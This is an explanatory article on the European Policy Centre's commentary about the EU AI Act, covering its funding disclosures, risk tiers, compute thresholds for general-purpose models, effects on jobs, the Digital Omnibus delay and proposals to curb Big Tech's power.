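# The European Policy Centre on the EU AI Act, from proposal to implementation

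## The think tank and the law it analysed

The European Policy Centre (EPC) is a think tank in Brussels that studies the institutions and policies of the European Union (EU). Since 2023 its analysts have written about the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which the European Commission describes on its *AI Act* page as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI in the world. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for the sale of others, and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. It has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its obligations start in stages, and an amending law of June 2026 postponed some of them.

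### The European Policy Centre

Three people founded the European Policy Centre (EPC) in 1996, according to its *About us* page: Stanley Crossick, a lawyer and lobbyist; John Palmer, a former European editor of The Guardian; and Max Kohnstamm, a Dutch diplomat who had worked closely with Jean Monnet in the early years of European integration. The EPC grew out of Crossick's consultancy and has been an international not-for-profit organisation under Belgian law since 2003. Its more than 350 members are companies, business federations, trade unions, embassies, local and regional authorities, NGOs, foundations and religious organisations. It lists Mastercard Europe and the Ukrainian Agri Council among its newest members.

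The European Policy Centre's analysts work in programmes, two of which have dealt with the AI Act: Europe's Political Economy, and Social Europe and Well-Being. Each year the management consults a Strategic Council of outside experts and proposes a work programme, which the Governing Board adopts. The centre's output is mostly short commentaries, policy briefs of a few pages that end in recommendations, longer discussion papers, and events. Many of the events are debates, held online or in person, and others are closed roundtables where analysts hear from invited experts before writing.

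The European Policy Centre (EPC) had an income of €5,822,087 in 2025, according to its *Financing* page. Of this, 57% (€3.3 million) came mainly from organisations that supported particular events and publications, and 17% came from membership fees. Grants made up about 21%, chiefly from the German foundation Stiftung Mercator (€436,135), the Belgian King Baudouin Foundation (€400,000) and the Norwegian energy company Equinor (€290,000). The remaining 5% was an operating grant from an EU programme. The EPC states that none of this money affects its independence, and it publishes a list of contributions above €3,000. Because so much of the income is tied to single projects, the notes in individual papers show who paid for what better than the yearly accounts do.

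### Four publications and their supporters

The EPC has published at least four pieces on the Act. The earliest of these, *AI won't be safe until we rein in Big Tech* (Riekeles and von Thun, 2023), is a commentary of 22 November 2023 that called for strict duties on the companies that develop large models. Georg Riekeles headed the EPC's political economy programme, and Max von Thun worked for the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies. The Guardian had already run a version of the piece. *AI and the future of work* (Grossi, Técourt and Torchio, 2024), a discussion paper on jobs, followed on 12 March 2024. The same three analysts published *Going beyond the AI Act* (Grossi, Torchio and Técourt, 2024), a policy brief on European competitiveness, on 18 June 2024. The most recent of the four, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), is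 a policy brief of 23 September 2025 on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document for developers of general-purpose models.

Each of the four pieces carries a notice that it reflects only its authors' views, so there is no EPC position on the Act to report. The range of authors is also narrow, since Giulia Torchio co-wrote three of the pieces.

Google supported "Reconciling the digital with the social", the project behind both 2024 papers. The discussion paper discloses this near the front and the policy brief at the end. Google develops general-purpose models, so the Act regulates it. The 2025 brief thanks experts from Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, and from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It mentions contributions to the text but no funding. The 2023 commentary names no project funder.

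These notes show that a relationship existed and where a reader might look for a slant. They omit the size of Google's contribution, whether anyone at Google commented on drafts, and what the thanked experts advised. The discussion paper also drew on a closed roundtable with trade unions, academics, employers, businesses and officials. Grossi and colleagues report points from that meeting without attribution, so a reader can't tell which came from unions and which from companies.

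The texts themselves provide only a weak test of influence. In the June 2024 brief, Grossi and colleagues proposed extending the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, to foreign cloud providers and possibly to AI providers. Google had no commercial reason to want that. But any seller of AI would welcome the March paper's forecast that generative AI will change tasks rather than destroy jobs in the near future. Torchio and Goodger want regulators to see risk reports before a model's release, which is close to what the Future of Life Institute campaigns for. Such agreement is poor evidence of influence, since authors tend to seek help from people who already think as they do.

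### Risk tiers and product safety

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 as a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. The Act takes a risk-based approach, meaning that the duties depend on how dangerous a use of AI is. eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the tiers with the Commission's own examples. The law bans uses in the top tier, such as social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour. High-risk systems, such as AI used in critical infrastructure, come next and must meet strict requirements before sale. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, have transparency duties so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, have no new duties.

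The tiers have kept this structure, but their contents have changed. In 2021 the proposed ban on social scoring covered only governments, whereas the European Commission now lists the practice without that limit. Its list has grown to nine banned practices. Eight bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, starts in December 2026. Grossi and colleagues counted three tiers in March 2024, while Torchio and Goodger counted four in 2025 because they included the tier without duties.

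A system's risk tier depends on its intended purpose, which is roughly the application the developer has in mind, according to the Centre for Future Generations, another think tank. It points out that a lift might be an AI system on a strict reading of the definition, and the purpose test helps keep the law from covering everything that runs on a chip. A system is high-risk if its purpose falls in a listed sensitive area, such as education, employment or credit, or if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot.

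The high-risk tier takes its procedures from the New Legislative Framework, the EU's 2008 scheme for product rules. A law states in general terms what a product must achieve, and standards bodies then write harmonised standards that turn those aims into technical specifications and tests. A manufacturer that follows the standards gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the product as complying with the law unless they find evidence that it doesn't. The standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow them has to prove compliance in some other way. Grossi and colleagues conclude that the Act essentially regulates AI systems as products, and say the reason is to make compliance easier for industry.

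For AI, the Commission gave the job to two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC. Torchio and Goodger expected the work to take up to three years. The Act sets out the requirements in broad language, and the standards supply the detail. Torchio and Goodger therefore slightly overstated the case when they wrote that these bodies are developing the required measures and that the Act itself does not contain them. But engineers need that detail, so their point about how much the law depends on outside bodies holds.

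### A hiring tool on its way to the market

The Commission gives software that sorts CVs for recruiters as one example of a high-risk system. A small company that develops such a tool is its provider under the Act, and starts by considering the tool's purpose. The tool is high-risk because it ranks job applicants, and employment is on the Act's list of sensitive areas. The company could not legally add a feature that reads the emotions of staff from video, however well tested, because the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons.

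The company then has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, the quality of training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. In a CV sorter, the data are the most likely source of problems. If the tool learned from the past decisions of an employer that mostly hired men, it may score women lower. The provider has to look for such bias and reduce it, but the Act does not set a limit on bias or specify how to measure it. A harmonised standard can do both, and a company that follows it gets the presumption of conformity. Without a standard, the company must work out its own method and be ready to defend it, which costs more and leaves it less certain of the result.

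The tool must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the requirements, before it goes on sale. For employment tools, the provider carries out this check without an outside inspector. The provider then signs a declaration, puts on the CE mark that also appears on toys and electrical goods, and may sell the tool anywhere in the EU. The employer that buys the tool, called the deployer, has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions and put a competent person in charge of overseeing the tool.

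No provider of a hiring tool has to go through these steps yet. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the standards were late and so was the naming of national authorities, according to Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission responded in November 2025 by proposing an amending law, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal moved the deadline for employment and the other listed uses to December 2027, according to BISI's *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*. Negotiators agreed the final text on 7 May 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, attacks it in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) as a rollback of safeguards before they apply.

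### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

The tiers assume that a system has an identifiable purpose, but a large language model has no single purpose. The same model can write advertisements, summarise court files or rank CVs, and each use would fall into a different tier. The 2021 proposal was poorly suited to such models. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity caught EU legislators by surprise after OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022. The legislators added rules that apply to the model itself, whatever anyone later builds on it.

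Grossi and colleagues give two reasons for the addition. Tools like ChatGPT could do harm in their own right, and they also affect whether the applications built on them can comply. For example, if the small company builds its CV sorter on another firm's large model, it may know little about the data used to build that model, and it can't correct a bias it can't trace. Requiring the model's developer to pass information down the chain puts part of the burden on the firm that has the knowledge. Some member states strongly opposed this idea in the 2023 negotiations.

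Article 51 of the Act divides general-purpose AI models into two classes, which the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* calls generic and systemic. Providers of generic models have duties on transparency and copyright. Models with systemic risk are those that could cause large-scale harm, and their providers have further duties on safety and security.

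The EU rules classify AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. An encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives two thresholds. The duties for general-purpose models apply above 10²³ FLOPs, and a model counts as posing systemic risk above 10²⁵, a hundred times as much. The higher threshold is in the Act. The lower one is only indicative and comes from guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025.

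A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from).

| Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOPs | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Below both thresholds |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
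| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | General-purpose with systemic risk |

The legal test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act uses training computation as a proxy for them. Developers can measure computation, and even predict it, before anyone has tested the model. The proxy is crude, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation. The Act therefore only presumes that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities. A provider may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may put a model below it in the stricter class.

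### The main dates

The Commission had set out its first ideas in a white paper in February 2020 (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024, *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*). The EPC commentary came out less than three weeks before the political agreement on the Act, and the discussion paper on jobs came out one day before Parliament's vote. When the 2025 brief came out, the duties for general-purpose models had applied for seven weeks, but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

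- **21 April 2021:** the Commission publishes its proposal.
- **December 2023:** Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reach a political agreement.
- **13 March 2024:** Parliament adopts the Act.
- **1 August 2024:** the Act enters into force.
- **February 2025:** the first eight bans take effect.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
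- **19 November 2025:** the Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, which becomes law in June 2026.
- **August 2026:** the Commission's AI Office can start to enforce the duties for new general-purpose models. For models already on the market, SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 2027.

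## The risk tiers and what they leave out

The European Policy Centre was discussing EU rules for AI before the Commission proposed any. It scheduled an online debate with the Egmont Institute, another Brussels think tank, for 23 February 2021, two months before the proposal. The speakers included Dragoș Tudorache, who later became one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, and Andreas Aktoudianakis, then the EPC's digital policy analyst. The invitation, the Egmont Institute's *Boosting AI uptake in Europe* (2021), describes a Europe that uses too little AI, citing weak private investment, slow uptake and a pressing need to remove regulatory barriers. It promises a discussion of what the Commission should put in its framework. The invitation is evidence of little beyond the organisers' interests, because it was written before the debate.

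The EPC's documented written analyses start in November 2023, though earlier ones may exist. Its analysts look at the risk tiers most closely in the March 2024 discussion paper.

### A law about uses

Grossi and colleagues commend the Act for its emphasis on transparency and accountability, but they list three worries. The rules deal with narrow use cases. Legislators wrote them before the technology had spread, whereas they usually regulate a product once it is in wide use. And in early 2024 it was unclear how authorities would implement and enforce them. Their main objection, separate from these three, is that the Act barely addresses AI's effect on the labour market as a whole.

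Suppose a hundred translation agencies each buy a tool that drafts translations. The tool is accurate, harms no user and isn't on the Act's high-risk list. Each agency then hires one fewer junior translator. Together they have cut a hundred entry-level jobs while obeying the law, and the Act doesn't require anyone to add up those effects.

Grossi and colleagues describe three ways generative AI could change work. In automation, software takes over a job. In augmentation, it takes over or speeds up some tasks while the worker keeps the job. They use "platformisation" to mean the growth of gig work, such as labelling data for AI developers, which people find through online platforms and do without an employee's protections. They expected augmentation and platformisation, with few redundancies in the near future.

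This forecast rests partly on the closed roundtable, where the discussion leaned against expecting mass unemployment. Participants also described how workers can lose skills. A task that employees once handled on their own may come to require only the narrower, different skills of operating a tool, and without training they may do it worse than before. The paper also cites a survey of companies that had adopted AI in five European countries, in which only 43% in finance and 45% in manufacturing had consulted workers or their representatives.

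The forecast also relied on slow adoption, for which the evidence was poor. Grossi and colleagues put the share of EU enterprises using at least one AI technology at 42%, a figure from a 2020 Commission survey, two years before ChatGPT. They also cite research on an online labour market where freelancers in exposed occupations, such as writing, lost both work and earnings, so generative AI was already a substitute for them. They took this as a sign of how precarious freelancers are, but it could equally have been an early warning for employees who do the same work.

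Their short-term recommendations are modest. They wanted employers to pay for training and trade unions to have a role in the AI Pact, under which companies make voluntary commitments ahead of the Act's deadlines. They also asked for rules on algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, monitors or rates people's work. In the longer term, they wanted the EU to move from regulating use cases to reducing broader harms to society. They don't explain what such a law would require, or of whom, and elsewhere in the paper they write that it is too early to tell whether further regulation is needed.

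Grossi and colleagues had hoped that the Platform Work Directive, a law on gig workers' rights that the Commission had proposed in 2021, would address algorithmic management. They thought a deal was unlikely before the European elections of June 2024, as member states had already rejected two compromises. But ministers approved a text on 11 March 2024, the day before the paper came out, and the directive became law later that year. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

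### Employment in the text of the Act

According to Grossi and colleagues, most AI uses in employment and worker management are either banned or high-risk under the Act. They cite a Commission web page from November 2023, before negotiators had agreed the final text. The final text supports their claim for software that makes or shapes decisions about workers, but not for tools that workers use themselves.

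| Use at work | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Reading employees' emotions from video | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Targeting job adverts, filtering applications, evaluating candidates | High-risk |
| Deciding on promotion or dismissal | High-risk |
| Assigning tasks by behaviour or personal traits, monitoring performance | High-risk |
| Converting CVs to a common layout without assessing anyone | Usually exempt as a narrow procedural task |
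| Drafting a report with a chatbot | Not on the high-risk list |

Article 6 exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human decision. A tool that profiles people can't use this exemption, so a CV sorter that scores applicants will normally stay high-risk.

The last row of the table matters most for a paper about generative AI. The employment category does not cover an employee who drafts with a chatbot, or a company that needs fewer drafters because of one. So the claim that the Act mostly covers employment holds only if "employment" means managing workers, and in that sense the claim is compatible with the paper's main objection.

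### The forecast and the evidence on jobs

EPC publications became more pessimistic about jobs within sixteen months. In *AI's impact on Europe's job market*, an op-ed of 25 July 2025, Pozzi, Kuiper and Valetto (2025) wrote that job displacement was quickly becoming a reality. They accepted that the AI Act protects people against harmful uses of AI at work, but objected that neither the Act nor the Commission's plan for AI adoption dealt with job losses. Of the three, only Elizabeth Kuiper, who heads the EPC's work on health and society, was on its staff.

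Some of their evidence is weaker than their tone suggests. They report a 35% fall in software developer jobs over five years, but those years include the end of the pandemic hiring boom and a steep rise in interest rates. They cite a McKinsey finding that 78% of firms used AI in 2024, whereas Eurostat counted 20% of EU enterprises in December 2025. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as warning that unemployment could rise by 10 to 20 percent within five years. Axios, which interviewed Amodei, reported a rise *to* 10–20%. The low end of that range is below the 12% that Pozzi and colleagues give for the euro area's peak in 2013, so it doesn't support their statement that even the most conservative estimate means a shock on the scale of the eurozone crisis.

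Their remedy was an "AI Social Compact" linked to the European Social Fund, the EU's main fund for employment and training. It would pay for income support and for retraining that goes beyond AI skills, since jobs such as nursing and plumbing may prove safer. They suggested expanding an existing EU fund for displaced workers, which had a budget of only €35 million a year.

Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper (2026) gave a more careful treatment in *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market*, published on 19 March 2026. They used 2024 survey data with 700,000 observations in 26 member states. They gave each occupation two scores. Exposure measures how far AI can perform the occupation's tasks, and complementarity measures whether AI is more likely to help the worker or replace them. Workers in occupations with above-average exposure count as likely to benefit if complementarity is also above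 average, and as likely to suffer if it is below average.

By this measure, Greece and Italy have the worst outlook, with 34% and 32% of workers likely to suffer and only 19% likely to benefit. Belgium, Denmark and Sweden are also highly exposed but have more workers who are likely to benefit. Women do worse than men because more of them work in clerical jobs. The highest earners are both the most exposed and the most likely to benefit.

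Both scores behind these percentages are relative to the EU average, so some workers would fall into the "likely to suffer" group however weak or strong AI became. The method can rank countries and groups, but it can't forecast job losses or the size of the shock.

Goodger and colleagues found mixed evidence of AI's effect on employment so far. Data from the United States and Denmark had shown no clear link between exposure to AI and total employment. One American study had found stagnating employment in the most exposed fields, with no comparable effect on workers in mid-career or later. Goodger and colleagues expected European companies to adjust by hiring fewer people before they dismissed anyone, because collective bargaining covers so many European workers. This would shift the burden to people just starting out.

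Later studies mostly fit that expectation. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The exception is a Statistics Canada study. According to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026), the agency found no broad evidence that AI was substantially cutting hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. The Canadian result is a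 reason for caution about the other two, because a weak economy affects new entrants first, with or without AI.

The March 2024 forecast therefore did fairly well on total employment, since nothing in these studies looks like mass redundancy. But Grossi and colleagues had looked for harm among freelancers, women and gig workers, and the clearest signs of it since then are among young people seeking a first job. The 2026 brief only partly corrects this. Goodger and colleagues want training programmes to focus on mid-career workers, who are both the most exposed and the best placed to benefit according to their scores, and they add apprenticeships and other routes into work as a further priority. They also warn that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are developing faster than exposure scores can track. The 2024 forecast, which covered only the "near future", is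 of little use for assessing these agents.

### Competitiveness

In the June 2024 brief, Grossi and colleagues see a second omission in the Act, which they criticise as mostly unrelated to measures that would strengthen Europe's technology industry. The only benefit they see for European companies is that duties on developers of large models would fall mainly on foreign firms.

The brief compares EU and US public funding for AI. The EU had made €2.1 billion available for research and development under its Digital Europe programme for 2021–2027, plus €665 million through two other schemes, while the US government spent $3.2 billion in 2023 alone. Spread evenly over seven years, the EU money comes to roughly €395 million a year, about an eighth of the American figure. This calculation isn't in the brief, though it would have strengthened the argument. But the EU total leaves out national budgets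 and most of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, so the real gap in public money is smaller. For private investment, the US share of the world market in 2023 was 70%, according to the brief.

Grossi and colleagues blame part of the private gap on the EU's failure to complete the Capital Markets Union, a long-running project to let savings and investment move freely between member states. They also think European finance neglects mid-sized companies, which are too big for start-up schemes but still need capital to grow.

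The brief reports that at least 62% of companies had trouble hiring IT specialists in 2021, but Eurostat's figure covers only companies that had tried to hire one. The brief proposes free training in many languages, paid for from existing EU funds, and recognition of vocational qualifications across borders. It also asks for a European database of AI jobs outside universities. Training alone might not keep people in Europe, since the brief says low pay and poor research facilities drive many graduates to the United States.

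They want the EU to invest in a fully European service for cloud computing, the rented capacity on which most European developers train their models. They don't say how much this would cost. Their most distinctive idea is that Europe should specialise in small language models, which need less data, computing power and capital. Research grants would support models for languages that American and Chinese developers serve badly.

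A focus on small models would suit the Act's thresholds. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, released in April 2024, has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token, its training took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs, just below the level at which the Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose. A European developer of such models could avoid most of the duties on general-purpose AI. But the brief cites Microsoft's announcement of Phi-3 as its reference for the promise of small models. The largest American companies were already building the kind of model that Europe was supposed to specialise in, and they could fund it from their other businesses.

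### What a product law can do

*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) traces the Act's approach back to the EU's product safety rules, and this origin offers a good reply to both complaints. Product safety laws work because someone can check a product before sale. The provider of a CV sorter can test whether it scores women lower, but not how it will affect the number of junior recruiters in Spain, because that depends on wages, demand and what competitors sell. Neither the provider nor an inspector could therefore check whether the tool met a duty to prevent job losses.

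The EU's legal powers also help explain what the Act leaves out. The Act rests mainly on the power to harmonise rules for the single market. In employment policy, the treaties let the EU coordinate and support member states but not harmonise their laws, while on working conditions and the consultation of workers it can set minimum standards by directive. Industrial policy mostly requires funding from budgets. The Act includes some help for industry, such as regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI under supervision before selling it, but no safety law could have closed the funding gap described in the June brief.

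Legislators did put a little labour law into the Act. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and member states may keep or adopt rules that protect workers better. Legislators could have gone somewhat further, for instance by requiring employers to consult workers instead of just informing them. That would have answered the roundtable's concern about tools introduced without training or discussion, though it would not have affected the hundred translation agencies.

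So the reply succeeds as a defence of the Act, but it doesn't rebut the demand for other laws. The later EPC authors seem to have accepted that some issues should be left to those laws. Goodger and colleagues' main legal proposal concerns the Quality Jobs Act, a law on working conditions that they expected in the second half of 2026. They want it to require employers to assess how AI will change workloads and skill requirements, and to extend the Platform Work Directive's rules on transparency and consultation to all sectors. They were not optimistic, because the Commission's roadmap for the law focused on enforcing existing protections. Parliament had asked in December 2025 for a dedicated proposal on algorithmic management.

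### The Digital Omnibus on AI

All three EPC labour-market pieces assume that the high-risk rules protect workers from bad hiring and management software, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed that protection. According to Linklaters' *EU Digital Omnibus*, the Commission proposed a 16-month delay, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The final law kept the December 2027 date for the listed high-risk uses, including hiring tools. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

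According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the proposal changed timing and procedure but kept the risk tiers and the substantive duties attached to them. The original Act also required companies to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it, and the Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such knowledge. The company requirement was the closest the Act came to the employer-funded training that the March 2024 paper had recommended.

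Industry had a serious argument for waiting, because without harmonised standards companies would have had to guess what compliance meant. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from a trade association of technology companies, describes the need for a delay as widely acknowledged and asks for simpler rules as well as later ones. The Good Lobby, a non-profit that helps citizens' groups influence policy, replies that a delay is not a solution and suspects that the Omnibus has made the rules more complicated. Both could be right, since the delay gives standards bodies time to finish but doesn't ensure that they will.

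The 16-month delay can affect job applicants long after it ends, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A CV sorter that goes on sale in the autumn of 2027 may stay outside the rules for years, and the delay gives companies more time to sell such tools. Data protection law still restricts fully automated decisions, and applicants can sue under discrimination law, but a rejected applicant rarely knows that software ranked them, let alone how. Under the high-risk duties, companies were meant to find bias before anyone had to sue over it. The absence of those duties will most affect people who apply for many jobs, including the young workers for whom the 2026 studies found the weakest hiring.

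The EPC has made little documented comment on the Omnibus. In March 2026, with negotiations under way, Goodger and colleagues noted that the AI literacy duty was "subject to ongoing simplification efforts" but took no position on them. Torchio had been more pointed in *A first look at the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*, a short analysis published in April 2025, seven months before the Commission proposed the delay. He observed that the Act would not be fully in place for another two years and called the Commission's commitment to enforcing it uncertain.

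## Rules for foundation models and the power of large companies

In the autumn of 2023, negotiators on the AI Act were deadlocked over foundation models, as most of them then called general-purpose AI models. Riekeles and von Thun wrote their commentary during this dispute. They were more concerned with the few companies that own the models than with how people use AI, and the Act's risk tiers don't cover that ownership. Two later EPC pieces discuss the same companies from the point of view of European businesses.

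### The dispute of autumn 2023

Parliament's position of June 2023 put obligations on every foundation model, whatever its risk. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) report in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that Parliament dropped this approach at a trilogue on 24 October. The negotiators moved towards a tiered approach, with stricter duties for only the most powerful models, most of which came from outside Europe.

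On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy turned against the plan in a technical committee of the Council. Two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, feared that the rules would put them at a disadvantage against richer American and Chinese competitors. Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) quotes the three governments' joint paper, which called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, documents that describe a model's capabilities and limits, and would face no sanctions at first. The governments reasoned that the risks come from applications of AI rather than the technology itself.

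On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. Eight days later the Council's presidency still did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament accepted the idea of a code but also wanted binding rules, and it largely got them in the final round of talks in December. The three governments' codes remained as a way for companies to show compliance with the law. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, although Parliament had already dropped its demand for heavy duties on all models.

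### The argument against relying on the companies

Riekeles and von Thun began with OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. He returned within days. To them, the episode showed that Europe could not rely on the goodwill of companies whose accountability was so uncertain. They also criticised the AI Safety Summit that Britain had hosted at Bletchley Park earlier that month, because its agreement on safety testing was voluntary. In their view, the summit's emphasis on "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, gave large companies a privileged place in the debate about regulating them.

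They argue that a few companies control the computing power, data and expertise needed to build a large model, so smaller developers sign one-sided deals with them or sell their businesses. They cite OpenAI's $13 billion partnership with Microsoft and Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind. The same large companies also run search engines, browsers and cloud services, which they can use to steer users towards their own models.

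From this they conclude that the market is prone to tipping, which means that an early lead grows until one or a few companies hold most of the market. Folkman (2024), in *Europe’s AI sector needs both more and less regulation*, describes how this could happen when more users provide more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. The effect is probably weaker than in social media, because a chatbot, unlike a social network, is no more useful to someone whose friends also use it. A summary of a May 2024 paper, European Sources Online's *Big Tech Rivalry Could Be the Key to Competition in AI* (2024), goes further and presents competition among the largest technology companies as a source of innovation. It advises authorities to preserve these companies' uncertainty about which business models will succeed, and not to try to shut them out.

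Events since then support the concern about resources better than the prediction that the market would tip. No single company has won the market for leading models, and OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with Google. But both have depended on the largest technology companies for money and computing power, OpenAI on Microsoft and Anthropic on Amazon and Google.

Riekeles and von Thun wanted competition authorities to investigate such partnerships and break them up where necessary. They did not expect this to be enough, because training is so expensive that even a competitive market would have few providers. Errors in a base model also spread to the products built on it. If ten hiring tools use a model that lowers applicants' scores for career breaks, a mother returning to work may get a low score from all ten, whereas tools with unrelated faults would probably not all reject her. Competition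 between the tools doesn't remove the shared fault, so they also wanted strict duties for providers of base models. They paid less attention to the possibility that competition reduces safety by pushing companies to release models too early.

### Fiduciary duties

Riekeles and von Thun wrote that the tiered obligations under negotiation would go "some way" towards reducing the risks, but that dominant providers also needed a general responsibility to act fairly and in the public interest. One of their two proposals was to impose fiduciary duties. A fiduciary has to act in someone else's interest, as a lawyer does for a client.

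They credit the idea to Jack Balkin of Yale Law School and Luigi Zingales of the University of Chicago, but the two men described different duties. Balkin (2015) argued that many online companies should owe duties to their customers and end users, who are encouraged to trust the companies but can't monitor what they do with personal information. According to Fortune (2019), Zingales thought a company like Google should owe a duty to society, with board members responsible for its social effects as well as its profits. Chicago Booth's *The new monopolies* proposes a similar duty for the boards of monopolies.

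Riekeles and von Thun don't choose between these versions, though the choice matters. The provider of a large model may sell access to a start-up that sells a hiring tool, which an employer then uses to reject applicants. The employer wants a quick shortlist, while a rejected applicant wants a careful reading and an explanation. The provider can't be loyal to both in the way a lawyer is loyal to one client. With a duty to society as a whole, the provider wouldn't have to pick a side, but a court would have very little to judge the provider's decisions against.

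Lina Khan and David Pozen had raised a related problem in their article *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They pointed out on the LPE Project's blog that directors of listed companies already owe duties to shareholders, so new duties to users could divide their loyalties. Khan was then a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, where von Thun now works. The institute publicised the criticism in *“Information Fiduciaries” Idea Won’t Fix Platform Monopolies*, but the 2023 commentary doesn't address it.

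OpenAI was a discouraging precedent. Its 2018 charter states that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, and a non-profit board with no obligation to maximise profit controlled the company. When that board dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave and he came back. A duty in EU law would be stronger than a charter because a regulator could enforce it, but the regulator would still need to know whose interests come first.

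A duty of care is easier to write into law than a duty of loyalty, because it can require a company to test its model, correct faults and report accidents without settling whose interests the company must put first. The Act's rules for the most capable models impose roughly such a duty of care.

### Public-utility status

The other proposal was to treat digital gatekeepers as public utilities, or "common carriers" in American law. A railway with this status has to carry any paying customer on fair terms. Riekeles and von Thun would apply this status to foundation models and the cloud services that host them, and add a duty to ensure safe operation. A provider that launched its own hiring tool could not then cut off a start-up that sells a competing one. This would address one-sided contracts more directly than a fiduciary duty would.

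It is hard to decide which companies should get the status and under which law. Riekeles and von Thun suggest the Digital Markets Act as one route. That law applies to companies that the Commission has named as gatekeepers for particular services, such as search engines. The first six, named in September 2023, included Microsoft and Google's parent company but not OpenAI, the company the commentary begins with, so a rule for existing gatekeepers would not have covered it. The law's list of services also did not include foundation models. It included cloud computing, but the Commission had not named any cloud provider as a gatekeeper for that service.

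Even an extended Digital Markets Act would cover only half of the proposal, because it regulates competition and not safety. The two aims can also conflict. A common carrier has to accept customers, but a careful model provider sometimes has to refuse them, such as one who wants to build a tool for spying on workers. Any such law would need to list the acceptable reasons for refusal, and a dominant company would have an incentive to stretch them.

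### What the Act adopted

The final Act contains neither proposal. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, its transparency duties for general-purpose models include giving information to companies that build on the models. Its safety and security duties apply only to models with systemic risk.

Legislators borrowed from EU platform law. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the class of models under stricter rules to the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on very large platforms, and the right to contest that classification to the Digital Markets Act. But legislators left out the Digital Markets Act's rules on how dominant companies treat their customers. When the Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, it may consider how many businesses use the model, but as a sign of possible harm rather than of market power.

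The stricter duties therefore apply only to the most advanced models, which is close to the "frontier" framing that Riekeles and von Thun had criticised. Discrimination and false answers, which worried them most, also occur in smaller models.

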